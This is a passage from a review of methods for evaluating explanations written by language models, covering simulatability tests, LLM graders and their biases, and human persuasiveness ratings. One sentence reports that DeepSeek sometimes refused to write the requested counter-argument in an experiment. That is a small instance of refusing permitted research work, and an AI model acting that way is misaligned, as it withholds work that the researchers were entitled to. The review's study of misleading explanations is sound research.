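If these scores measure the quality of an explanation, a bad explanation should score badly. Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations explained*, tested this using a procedure called GEISER. One model receives a pair of texts and the correct relation between them, and explains why the relation holds. A second model receives the texts and the explanation as a hint, and has to identify the relation. The second model's accuracy is the explanation's score. The researchers also had the first model explain when the correct relation might not hold, which produced explanations that argued against the right answer. To limit how often the explanations gave away the answer, they replaced words such as "yes" and "contradiction" with "XXX".

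Three small open models, versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek, served as both writers and readers of explanations, in all combinations. The tasks were StrategyQA, e-SNLI, an Italian counterpart to e-SNLI, and e-CARE, which asks whether one event caused another. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three readers, with a range where the result depends on which model wrote the explanation.

| Task | No explanation | Human-written | Model argues for the right answer | Model argues against it |
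|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64–0.95 | 0.42–0.60 |
| StrategyQA | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.49–0.54 |
| e-CARE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68–0.89 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Italian pairs | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58–0.67 | 0.20–0.34 |

Arguments against the right answer lowered accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations of task and writer model. Most of the exceptions came from DeepSeek. The researchers read a sample of these explanations and found that the model had sometimes refused to argue against the right answer. In other cases, it began with a long stretch of ordinary reasoning and hit the length limit before reaching the misleading part.

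Zaninello and colleagues treat accuracy as a proxy for quality and report that models' explanations consistently beat human-written ones. That may be because the models wrote stronger hints. Masking removes only the words on a list, so a paraphrase can still reveal the answer. On the Italian task, all three model readers scored 0.67 with DeepSeek's arguments for the right answer and 0.20 with its arguments against it, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 without explanations. These identical scores suggest that the readers were largely taking the answer from the text.

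GEISER's results are best understood as measuring influence. The explanations moved the model readers towards whichever answer they argued for, which raised accuracy when the researchers had assigned the right answer and usually lowered it when they had assigned a wrong one. The score reflects truth only because the researchers already had the correct answers. A developer without them can still measure how far an explanation moves a model reader towards the system's answer, but a good argument should move the reader a long way whether that answer is right or wrong.

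A correct final answer doesn't show that the explanation was true. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, counted an explanation as useful if people answered wrongly before seeing it and correctly afterwards. One explanation they counted as useful was for the question of whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It said that the movement began in the late 1600s, but the movement flourished in the 1920s. The false date still led people to the right answer, "yes", because it put the movement before Capone's lifetime.

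### Whether a model reader can stand in for a person

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a model reader to approximate usefulness to people, citing an established positive correlation between an explanation's usefulness to models and to people. The correlation is positive, but the early evidence for it was not strong. Three of the researchers behind LAS took the model reader's place on 600 examples, and their scores for individual explanations correlated with the model's at 0.29. Often an explanation had confused the model but not the person, or the person hadn't needed it. When crowd workers rated explanations, their ratings did not follow LAS at all. The best predictor of a high rating was leakage, which LAS was meant to control for.

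One way to avoid leakage is to test the explanation on a related follow-up question. Stating the answer to the original question then helps only if the follow-up has the same answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this approach as counterfactual simulatability, and Mayne and colleagues used it with their gain score.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with models and people. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model reader and about 15 for a stronger one. For 28 human volunteers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The comparison is inexact because the volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations, and because the model readers could decline to guess, so their accuracy may have risen partly because they guessed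 more often. But a model reader's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Some were right at first but changed their minds because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up. One reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the system would call police officers dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

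The choice of model reader can also build the desired result into the test. In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) evaluated explanations of numerical forecasts by having GPT-4 use them to reproduce the forecasts. They rejected Llama-3 for the role because it did worse with explanations, and their method needed a model that explanations helped. Their scores still agreed moderately with human judgements. As a control, they also gave GPT-4 an explanation of a random forecast instead of the real one. Across their 15 combinations of dataset and forecasting method, GPT-4's average error was 0.48 with no explanation, 0.41 with an explanation of the random forecast and 0.37 with the proper one. An explanation of the wrong forecast therefore produced about two thirds of the apparent benefit, probably because it still described the past data. Without this control, the whole improvement would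 have been attributed to the proper explanation.

Joshi and colleagues made the most direct attempt to link how much an explanation helps a model with how much it helps people. They first found that an explanation's usefulness to people had almost no relation to its BERTScore or to whether the system's answer was right. They then devised GEN-U, which measures whether an explanation helps a model answer similar questions it has not seen, and found that it tracked usefulness to people better. In tests with people, a system trained to write explanations with high GEN-U scores produced 2% more useful explanations and 4% fewer misleading ones.

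## Grading explanations with a language model, and what the grades predict

The most direct way to have a language model judge an explanation is to ask it for a grade. The model needs neither a reference explanation nor the right answer, so developers can grade almost any text with little effort.

### How a grader arrives at a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known procedure. The developer writes a prompt that describes the task and defines one criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary, scored from 1 to 5. From this prompt, the grader writes evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The grader then receives the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary in a final prompt and responds with a score.

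Graders usually answer in whole numbers and may give the same one, such as 3, to most texts, which leaves many ties. G-Eval separates the texts by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the grader gives to each:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

If the grader gives a probability of 0.2 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5, or 4.1. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it grade each text 20 times and used the share of each grade as its probability.

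GPT-4's scores for news summaries had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with people's ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, compared with 0.225 for BERTScore and 0.165 for ROUGE-L. This is a large improvement, but a correlation of 0.514 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how people ranked the summaries. Removing the evaluation steps lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.500.

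The standard was people's ratings, as in the earlier validation studies. In the fingerprint experiment, such ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Biases of position, length and family

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes three biases in language-model graders. A grader may favour a text because of its position in the prompt, because of its length, or because the grader wrote it. To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked graders to compare the two similar answers. All the graders showed a strong position bias, and most favoured the answer that came first.

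This kind of position bias arises only when a grader compares texts, so G-Eval avoids it by scoring one text at a time. For comparisons, evaluators usually ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdict changes. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes position bias as relatively easy to address by reordering the options.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how strongly these biases persisted in five graders from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all released in 2024 or 2025. When both answers were identical, no grader favoured one position by more than 4 percentage points. Identical answers are an easy test, however, because a grader can detect that they match. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that graders that handle both images and text varied widely in how consistent their verdicts were when the order of two different answers changed.

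Reversing the order can also make grading less accurate. On 400 comparisons for which Soumik had human verdicts, it raised all five graders' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. But on another set, where one answer was clearly better and the other was superficially appealing, it lowered all five graders' agreement with the correct verdict by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Some graders that had picked the better answer the first time changed their verdict when the order changed, and the rule turned a correct verdict into a tie.

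Length bias varies between models. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. Llama 3.3 chose the padded version 44 percentage points more often than the original, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40 points. GPT-4o was almost neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the original by 12 points.

Length bias also affects the grading of arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models debated in front of a GPT-4-Turbo judge with instructions to write 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count, and the judge favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. A developer can cap the length of explanations or adjust scores for length. Changing the grading prompt is less dependable, since none of the methods Soumik compared reduced length bias in every grader.

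Early evidence on whether graders favour their own family, meaning models from the same developer, was unclear, and the 2023 paper on the three biases had too little data to settle the question. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave news summaries by GPT-3.5 a higher average score than summaries by freelance writers, even where people preferred the human version. They suggest that a model may apply the same idea of quality when writing and grading. But the people in that comparison hardly agreed with one another, so their preferences are a weak standard. *MM-JudgeBias* reports more recent evidence that graders tend to score their own outputs higher. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends always using a grader from a different family than the system under test. Averaging scores from graders in several families is a weaker control, because each grader still contributes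 its own preference.

The largest bias in Soumik's tests was a preference for formatting, which developers seldom control for. Four of the five graders preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, by margins of 40 to 76 percentage points. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Having the grader analyse the answers step by step before its verdict reduced the preference in some models, and removing the formatting before grading would eliminate it.

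Other biases matter especially for explanations of wrong answers. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, graders reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adds that graders may be swayed by authoritative references and may overlook logical fallacies. An explanation of a false answer can easily have a confident tone and a reference, and the paragraph about how fingerprints form relies on a fallacy.

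Combining the controls can help a good deal. Soumik's best set-up, which combined a list of criteria, step-by-step analysis and both orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest figure for any grader on those 400 comparisons. But on the set with superficially appealing answers, the same combination cut Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%, so developers need to test a control on the grader and the kind of text they plan to use.

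### Persuasiveness as a grade

Some researchers use graders to measure persuasiveness itself. In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026) generated explanations for why a person might like a song or film. Three programs made the recommendations. One looked for users with similar tastes, another found hidden patterns in people's choices, and the third recommended whatever was most popular.

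The researchers explained each recommendation with a fixed template and with a language model prompted in four ways. The minimal prompt gave only the item and one sentence on how the recommender worked. The other three added the user's profile and history, and one of these also instructed the model to write as a critic for a personalised newsletter. GPT-4.1-mini graded every explanation from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. The table gives the grades for two of the music recommenders. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the critic-style explanations in the table.

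| Recommender and explanation | Persuasiveness | Transparency | Satisfaction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar listeners, template | 3.05 | 3.92 | 3.05 | 5.00 |
| Similar listeners, critic | 4.72 | 3.74 | 4.72 | 4.60 |
| Most popular, template | 1.97 | 1.01 | 1.97 | 2.76 |
| Most popular, critic | 4.36 | 3.40 | 4.36 | 4.62 |

The grades for persuasiveness and satisfaction differ by no more than 0.03 in any of the 30 combinations of dataset, recommender and explanation type. Both grades evidently reflect the same overall impression, so the persuasiveness grade measures nothing specific to persuasion.

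The popularity recommender uses no information about the user. Its template correctly gave the song's popularity as the reason for the recommendation, and the grader scored it 1.01 for transparency. The critic's version connected the song to the listener's tastes, which had played no part in the choice, and scored 3.40 for transparency and 4.62 for accuracy. Accuracy meant agreement with the user's known preferences. The grader was given the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but could not check the stated reason against how the recommender worked. Oshchepkov and Tommasel warn that such explanations may persuade people to accept recommendations that have little basis.

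They also report that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore fell as the grades rose. On both datasets, ranking the four prompts by ROUGE-1 gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by persuasiveness. For music, the minimal prompt had the highest ROUGE-1 score (0.419) and the lowest average persuasiveness (3.25), while the critic had the lowest ROUGE-1 score (0.259) and the highest average persuasiveness (4.62).

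This result is weaker evidence about the older metrics than it seems, because the reference texts were the templates, whose average persuasiveness grade for music was only 2.77. A metric that rewards resemblance to poorly graded texts will naturally correlate negatively with the grades. Oshchepkov and Tommasel acknowledge that low overlap with a template reflects a difference in style, not lower quality. No users took part, so it is unknown whether the critic's explanations would have led anyone to play a song.

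### High grades for energy forecasts

Two papers from one research group together follow explanations from grading to use. For the earlier paper, *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity consumption. They varied the forecasting model, the language model that wrote the explanation, the prompt and the information it contained.

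Some prompts included the results of SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input raised or lowered a forecast. For the week of 9 November 2009, the forecasting model started from a base of 177.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The time of year added 24.0, consumption six weeks earlier subtracted 13.5 and the previous week's consumption subtracted 11.8. Several smaller adjustments brought the forecast to 175.4 kWh. Most householders could understand little of such a list, and the language model had to put it into plain words.

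GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded the explanations with G-Eval, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They limited each explanation to 200 words and six bullet points, partly to control for length bias.

| Writer | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.71 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.78 |
| GPT-4o | 4.73 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.39 | 3.99 |

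The two higher-scoring models received grades between about 4.0 and 4.8. Each had a model from its own family among the graders, while Llama did not. Llama was by far the smallest of the three and may have deserved last place, but these grades cannot separate the quality of its explanations from any bias graders had toward their own family.

The helpfulness grade is close to a prediction of how well a user could use the explanation. The grader had to judge, as a non-technical user would, whether the explanation gave enough information to decide how close the forecast was to the true value. A 5 meant the explanation made the forecast's accuracy very clear.

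These grades hardly varied with the quality of the forecasts. In the three test weeks, the best forecasting model, XGBoost, was off by 4% to 16%, and a deliberately weak neural network was off by 26% to 36%. Explanations of XGBoost's forecasts averaged 4.43 for helpfulness, and explanations of the neural network's forecasts averaged 4.29. Such similar grades are defensible if the explanations warned readers about the weaker model, but the grades don't show whether a reader would have noticed. The researchers acknowledged that they had measured the explanations' quality and not their utility.

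### Five tasks for model readers

The follow-up study, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026), kept XGBoost, SHAP and a simple prompt, a combination that had received high grades at low cost. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote explanations for 60 test weeks. The same two models then served as readers, told to act as someone with a limited background in machine learning and statistics. Over five experiments they made 2,730 judgements and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

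| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Same task, with a placebo condition | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| 3. Predict how changed inputs would alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Judge reliability, normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
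| 5. Judge reliability, altered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the first experiment, the readers judged whether each forecast's error was under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or 30% and above. They were right 35.8% of the time when they saw only the forecast and its inputs. Adding the SHAP values gave 38.3%, adding the forecasting model's average accuracy gave 39.2%, and adding both gave 41.7%. The explanation restated both, so the fair test of its contribution was to show it alongside them. The readers were then right 39.2% of the time.

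The third experiment tested whether readers understood how the forecasting model worked. The researchers changed the three inputs that most influenced a forecast, for example by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by 25%. Readers saw the SHAP values, with or without the explanation of the original forecast, and predicted whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or within 5% of the original.

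The fourth tested learning. Readers studied the five preceding weeks, with the true consumption and the size of each error, and then estimated the error for a new week. Some also had explanations for those five weeks, but none had one for the new week. With explanations, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 30.9% to 40.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 41.8% to 40.9%.

None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant. The error-estimation tasks may also have been close to impossible. The error fell between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time. That is better than the readers' average in any condition of the first two experiments. The prompt told readers not to default to a safe middle answer. If the inputs and SHAP values hardly indicate how large an error will be, an explanation of them can't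 do much better.

In the first experiment, the program also failed to read a confidence rating in 95 of the 720 judgements, and all 95 counted as wrong. They made up 16% of the judgements with an explanation and 11% of those with the same figures but no explanation. Without them, accuracy is 46.5% with explanations and 46.7% with the figures alone, so the apparent small loss from adding explanations almost disappears.

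### The placebo explanation

An explanation might affect readers through what it says or simply because fluent text is present. Similarly, patients may feel better after taking any pill, so medical researchers compare the drug with a placebo. In a 1978 psychology study, Ellen Langer and colleagues applied this idea to justifications, using reasons that contained no information.

Lukassen and colleagues made placebos by shuffling the real explanations so that each week got one written for a different week. The placebos matched the real explanations in style, format and typical length, but described another forecast. All readers saw the correct inputs, SHAP values and accuracy figures for the week. They estimated the forecast's error with no explanation, the right one or the placebo.

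The difference in accuracy between the placebo and no explanation, which measures the effect of seeing a text, was 0.8 percentage points. The difference between the real explanation and the placebo, which measures the effect of the right content, was 2.1 points. Neither was statistically significant.

Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real one. The researchers conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence, but the evidence for this is weak. The increase with real explanations was significant (p = 0.002), but the increase with placebos narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The difference between real and placebo explanations was not significant either, but this does not show that their effects were equal.

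The readers also differed in a way the averages don't show. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the real explanation but only to 3.71 with the placebo, so the content seems to have affected its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence stayed at 4.00 with the real explanation and rose to 4.09 with the placebo.

The placebos also contained some of the right content. GPT-4o's explanation for the week of 9 November 2009 has six bullet points, three of which cover the forecasting model's general accuracy and how far to trust it. The accuracy figures are true of every week, so the test can show only what week-specific content adds. The control in *XForecast* had the same weakness.

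Confidence did not rise with explanations in every experiment. It went from 3.97 to 4.00 in the third and stayed at 3.57 in the fourth. In the first, it rose from 3.33 to 3.81 when readers received the SHAP values and accuracy figures. Adding the explanation raised it to 3.92, but this further increase was not significant. A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to a person's. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, model judges were consistently overconfident, while people judging the same debates were underconfident.

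### Forecasts from altered inputs

The fifth experiment produced the only clear effect on accuracy. The researchers replaced the previous seven weeks' consumption with figures far out of season. An average week was about 177 kWh, but the altered figures started from about 51 kWh in the cold months and 328 kWh in the warm ones. They reran the forecasting model and SHAP on these inputs, and the language models wrote new explanations of the results. Readers then judged whether each forecast was reliable. The prompt defined an unreliable forecast as one whose inputs looked unusual or far from the model's training data.

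Readers flagged 30% of the altered forecasts as unreliable when they had no explanations, and 15% when they had them. Their acceptance of normal forecasts rose slightly, from 95.0% to 98.3%. The gap in acceptance between normal and altered forecasts therefore shrank from 25 percentage points to 13, so the explanations made readers worse at telling the two apart.

Most of the change came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of the altered cases when given no explanation and 29% when given one. GPT-4o missed nearly all of them either way, flagging 5% without an explanation and 0.8% with one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well notice when a household's winter electricity use is less than a third of its average.

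Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the explanations made strange inputs sound normal. The language model's prompt included the season and the past consumption, so its explanations could have pointed out that the two did not fit. Instead, they described how the inputs had produced the forecast, which was faithful to the SHAP values but did not help in spotting the problem. The prompt also included accuracy figures from normal weeks, which no longer applied.

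Even with normal inputs, an explanation could reassure readers too much. GPT-4o ended its explanation for 9 November 2009 with "You can reasonably trust the prediction; consider a ±25 kWh margin." The household used 208.2 kWh that week, nearly 33 kWh more than forecast.

### What the five experiments establish

Lukassen and colleagues call their result a gap between quality and usefulness. Their experiments support the claim that explanations from a set-up with high grades can fail to help, and can do harm when the inputs are unusual. A developer who releases explanations because a grader gave them a 4.5 is taking a risk that the grade does not measure.

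These results do not show that grades and usefulness are unrelated, because the study had no poor explanations for comparison. The researchers deliberately kept quality high, judging it by earlier grades for the same set-up, and left out Llama-3 partly because its explanations had scored poorly. Poor explanations might have helped even less. Grades might therefore be good at identifying useless explanations, even if they fail to separate useful ones from the rest.

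Of the two remaining writers, DeepSeek-R1 had averaged 4.66 in the earlier grading and GPT-4o 4.29. In the first four experiments, readers did about equally well with explanations from either writer, and the slight differences in the first two favoured GPT-4o. This comparison is the closest the data come to testing whether higher-graded explanations help readers more, and it gives no sign that they do. But the difference in grades was small and may partly reflect DeepSeek-R1's grading of its own work.

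The first four experiments also do not establish that explanations had no effect on accuracy, because with only 60 weeks the estimates are very uncertain. In the third experiment, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.79 to 2.37. An odds ratio is the factor by which the explanation multiplies the odds of a right answer. For a week on which a reader would otherwise be right half the time, this interval corresponds to accuracy between 44% and 70%. To conclude that the effect was negligible, the researchers required a 95% probability that it lay within a range they had defined as too small to matter. The probabilities for the four experiments were between 13% and 35%.

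The other main limitation is that the readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The explanations were meant for people who cannot interpret SHAP values, but these models probably can, whatever a prompt tells them about their background. The models also received the SHAP values or accuracy figures in every comparison. The researchers excluded conditions with an explanation but no figures because the explanation would have passed on information from the figures. A householder would need an explanation mainly to get that information.

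Lukassen and colleagues expect the gap to be larger with people, because fluent writing may sway them more. It could also be smaller, since people have more to gain from a plain-language translation. A direct test would be to give householders explanations with low, medium and high grades, without the SHAP values, and measure how well they judge the forecasts.

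## Asking people which explanation is more persuasive

Researchers trust a metric or a language-model grader to the extent that it agrees with people. They could instead ask people directly how persuasive an explanation is. People can rate one explanation at a time on a scale, or compare two and choose the more persuasive one.

### Rating scales and pairwise choice

Rating scales for persuasiveness measure different things. *Can I Influence You?* (Thomas et al., 2019) lists the items in earlier scales. In one scale, people rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that a system would influence them or be convincing. In another, they rate whether messages are compelling, logical and plausible. People answering the item about influence predict an effect on themselves, while people rating how logical a message is judge the text. A reader can find an explanation logical without changing their mind,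 so two scales may rank the same explanations differently.

People also use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%. A 4 from a strict rater may therefore reflect more approval than a 5 from a generous one.

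Pairwise choice avoids this problem because only the order counts. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described the method, called comparative judgement, in 1927, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) applies it to translations. Pairwise choices modestly improved agreement in the aesthetic study, where the correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with choices and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people judging captions worked faster and agreed more often when they compared than when they rated, but neither this study nor the aesthetic one asked about persuasiveness.

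The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the amount of work. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) explains that each annotator needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to cover n texts. Nine explanations of one answer therefore take 36 comparisons, but only nine ratings. Ranking small groups reduces the work, since putting five explanations in order settles ten comparisons.

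Pairwise choice also doesn't show how persuasive either explanation is, so an explanation can win even when both are unpersuasive. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because "equally persuasive" may mean equally good or equally bad. People also differ in how often they declare ties. In the aesthetic study, the rate ranged from 0 to 26% across annotators, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

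### Nine models defend the same choice

*Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) applied pairwise choice to explanations written by versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are now several generations old, so the paper's ranking of them is mainly of historical interest, but its method and the gaps in it are still relevant.

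Each model received a controversial topic and two arguments on the same side of it, and had to recommend one argument and justify the choice. For the topic "Flu vaccination should not be mandatory", one argument was based on bodily autonomy. The other was that forcing people into a system they distrust might turn them against conventional medicine altogether. One model recommended the autonomy argument on the grounds that it presented an ethical principle that applies consistently across situations, while the other argument was valid but less persuasive. Such a choice has no factual answer, so the closest thing to a right answer was the argument that human annotators had preferred when the dataset was built.

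The researchers started with 400 argument pairs on 20 topics and kept only the 30 for which all nine models chose the argument the annotators preferred. This made the comparison fairer, because if two models had chosen different arguments, people might have voted for the argument they liked instead of the better explanation. But the filter removed more than 90% of the pairs, and the remaining ones are probably those with the most obvious choice. It also removed every explanation of a choice the annotators disagreed with.

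Nine models each explained 30 argument pairs, producing 270 explanations and 1,080 possible comparisons. Elaraby and colleagues randomly selected 360 of these comparisons, then discarded explanations that were incoherent or merely repeated the chosen argument, leaving 204 comparisons. One explanation discarded as incoherent read, in full, "argument 1 is more convincing than argument 2". The basic versions of Llama 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions, failed this check so consistently that the researchers left them out of the ranking, which then covered seven models.

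Three workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each comparison. They chose the more persuasive explanation or rated the two as equal, and wrote a sentence or two about why. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In a trial run, workers had agreed perfectly when the explanations differed greatly in length and detail, but their alpha was 0.55 when the explanations were of similar length.

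Agreement can be much lower. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people picked the same argument as more persuasive only 56.0% of the time. This raw percentage is barely above the 50% expected if both people chose at random between two options.

### Turning votes into a ranking

Elaraby and colleagues scored each explanation against its rivals for the same argument pair:

score = number of wins + 0.5 × number of ties

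Suppose that, of three explanations, A beats B and both tie with C. A scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, C scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and B scores 0.5. The scores always add up to the number of comparisons, here three. A gets the highest rank, 3, followed by C with 2 and B with 1. A model's final figure is its average rank across all the argument pairs.

The table gives the resulting order, with 1 as the most persuasive. GPT-4 also judged the same comparisons as the workers, then all the comparisons from a larger, similarly filtered set of 144 argument pairs.

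| Model that wrote the explanations | Workers' order | GPT-4's order, same comparisons | GPT-4's order, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 4 | 6 (tied) |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 7 | 7 | 6 (tied) |

The order of the models is safer to use than the average ranks that produced it. Elaraby and colleagues report that the workers gave Llama2-70B-Chat an average rank of 7.00, with a standard deviation of 1.09, on a scale meant to run from 1 to 7. If 7 were the highest possible rank, every rank would have to be 7 to produce that average, and the standard deviation would be zero. Some ranks must therefore have been above 7, perhaps because the excluded models still counted towards the scale. Until this is resolved, the difference between two models'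 averages has no clear meaning.

Even the ranking is based on few comparisons. With 204 comparisons spread over about 200 explanations, each explanation took part in roughly two, whereas a complete contest among seven would have given it six. Under the scoring rule, an unjudged comparison adds nothing to the score, just like a loss, and the researchers do not explain how they allowed for this. Random sampling should spread the missing comparisons fairly evenly among the models, but models ranked next to each other could still easily change places.

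### What the winning explanations had in common

Elaraby and colleagues tested whether models that are better at the task also defend their choices more persuasively. They compared each model's persuasiveness rank, as judged by GPT-4, with how often it chose the annotators' favourite in the unfiltered data, and found no statistically significant correlation in either dataset. On the larger one, both Vicuna models matched the annotators more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, yet their explanations ranked lower.

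With only seven models, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a fairly strong link between the two measures. It also scored the models' choices on all the argument pairs but compared their explanations only on pairs where every model had agreed with the annotators. It therefore could not test whether a model argues as persuasively for a poor choice as for a good one.

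The researchers then looked for features of the text that predicted a high rank. Workers had marked each explanation for contrast (giving reasons against the rejected argument) and novelty (adding information or a perspective missing from both arguments). The researchers used a statistical model to predict an explanation's rank from its contrast, novelty and length. SHAP, a method that measures each input's contribution to a prediction, showed that contrast mattered most, then length, then novelty.

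High-ranking explanations had more contrast and more novelty than low-ranking ones, but longer explanations have more room for both. When Elaraby and colleagues compared only explanations within 20% of each other in length, the difference in contrast remained significant but the difference in novelty did not. Novelty may have seemed persuasive partly because long explanations tend to contain more of it. It was also harder for the workers to identify, with an alpha of 0.31 compared with 0.82 for contrast, and errors in measuring a feature usually make its effect look smaller.

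Llama2-70B-Chat and GPT-4, the workers' top two models, gave reasons against the rejected argument in most of their explanations, while most of the other models' explanations did not. Even with length controlled for, workers may have been responding to this contrast or to some other quality of the two models' writing. The effect may also be specific to choosing between two arguments, since Joshi and colleagues found that contrast had little influence on usefulness in a different task.

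An experiment with Llama2-7B-Chat came closer to a causal test. The researchers told the model to write two sentences for its chosen argument and two against the other. When GPT-4 judged the explanations in a contest of nine entries, the model's average rank rose from 4.31 to 6.65, still below GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama. Asking the model to assess its own explanation and improve it if necessary raised the average only to 5.15. But the four-sentence format made explanations longer as well as more contrastive, so either change could explain the gain.

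One published example, on whether to promote autonomous cars, shows another effect such a prompt can have. The chosen argument was that sensors and machine vision would advance. The rejected one was that autonomous vehicles, especially trucks, would be safer and that relatively few people would lose their jobs. Llama2-7B-Chat's first explanation was a single sentence that preferred the technology argument for its wider benefits. Its contrastive explanation was four sentences long. It described the rejected argument as a point about job losses, although that argument was that there would be relatively few, and it listed the safety of trucks, a point from the rejected argument, as a reason for its own choice. A careful reader would object to both, but a worker comparing the two explanations quickly might notice only that the contrastive one engages with the alternative and the other barely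 does.

### GPT-4 as a judge of persuasiveness

Elaraby and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge because human comparisons were too expensive for thousands of pairs of explanations. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, the usual control for position bias. On the comparisons that the workers had also judged, it ordered 19 of the 21 pairs of models as they did, for a Kendall correlation of 0.81. It disagreed with them about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and about the two Vicuna models, both adjacent pairs in the workers' ranking. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 can detect large differences in persuasiveness but may disagree with people about small ones. GPT-4 also ranked GPT-3.5's explanations above its own, so it showed no obvious self-preference.

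Graders match people less closely on single comparisons than on the order of the models, which they can get nearly right. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) checked two graders against 211 of the human verdicts released by Elaraby and colleagues, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 Turbo, which they identify as the original study's grader, reached 0.46. The later GPT-4o reached 0.62 and gave the same verdict as the workers 77% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the language-model grader matched the human majority at a similar rate, 72.0%.

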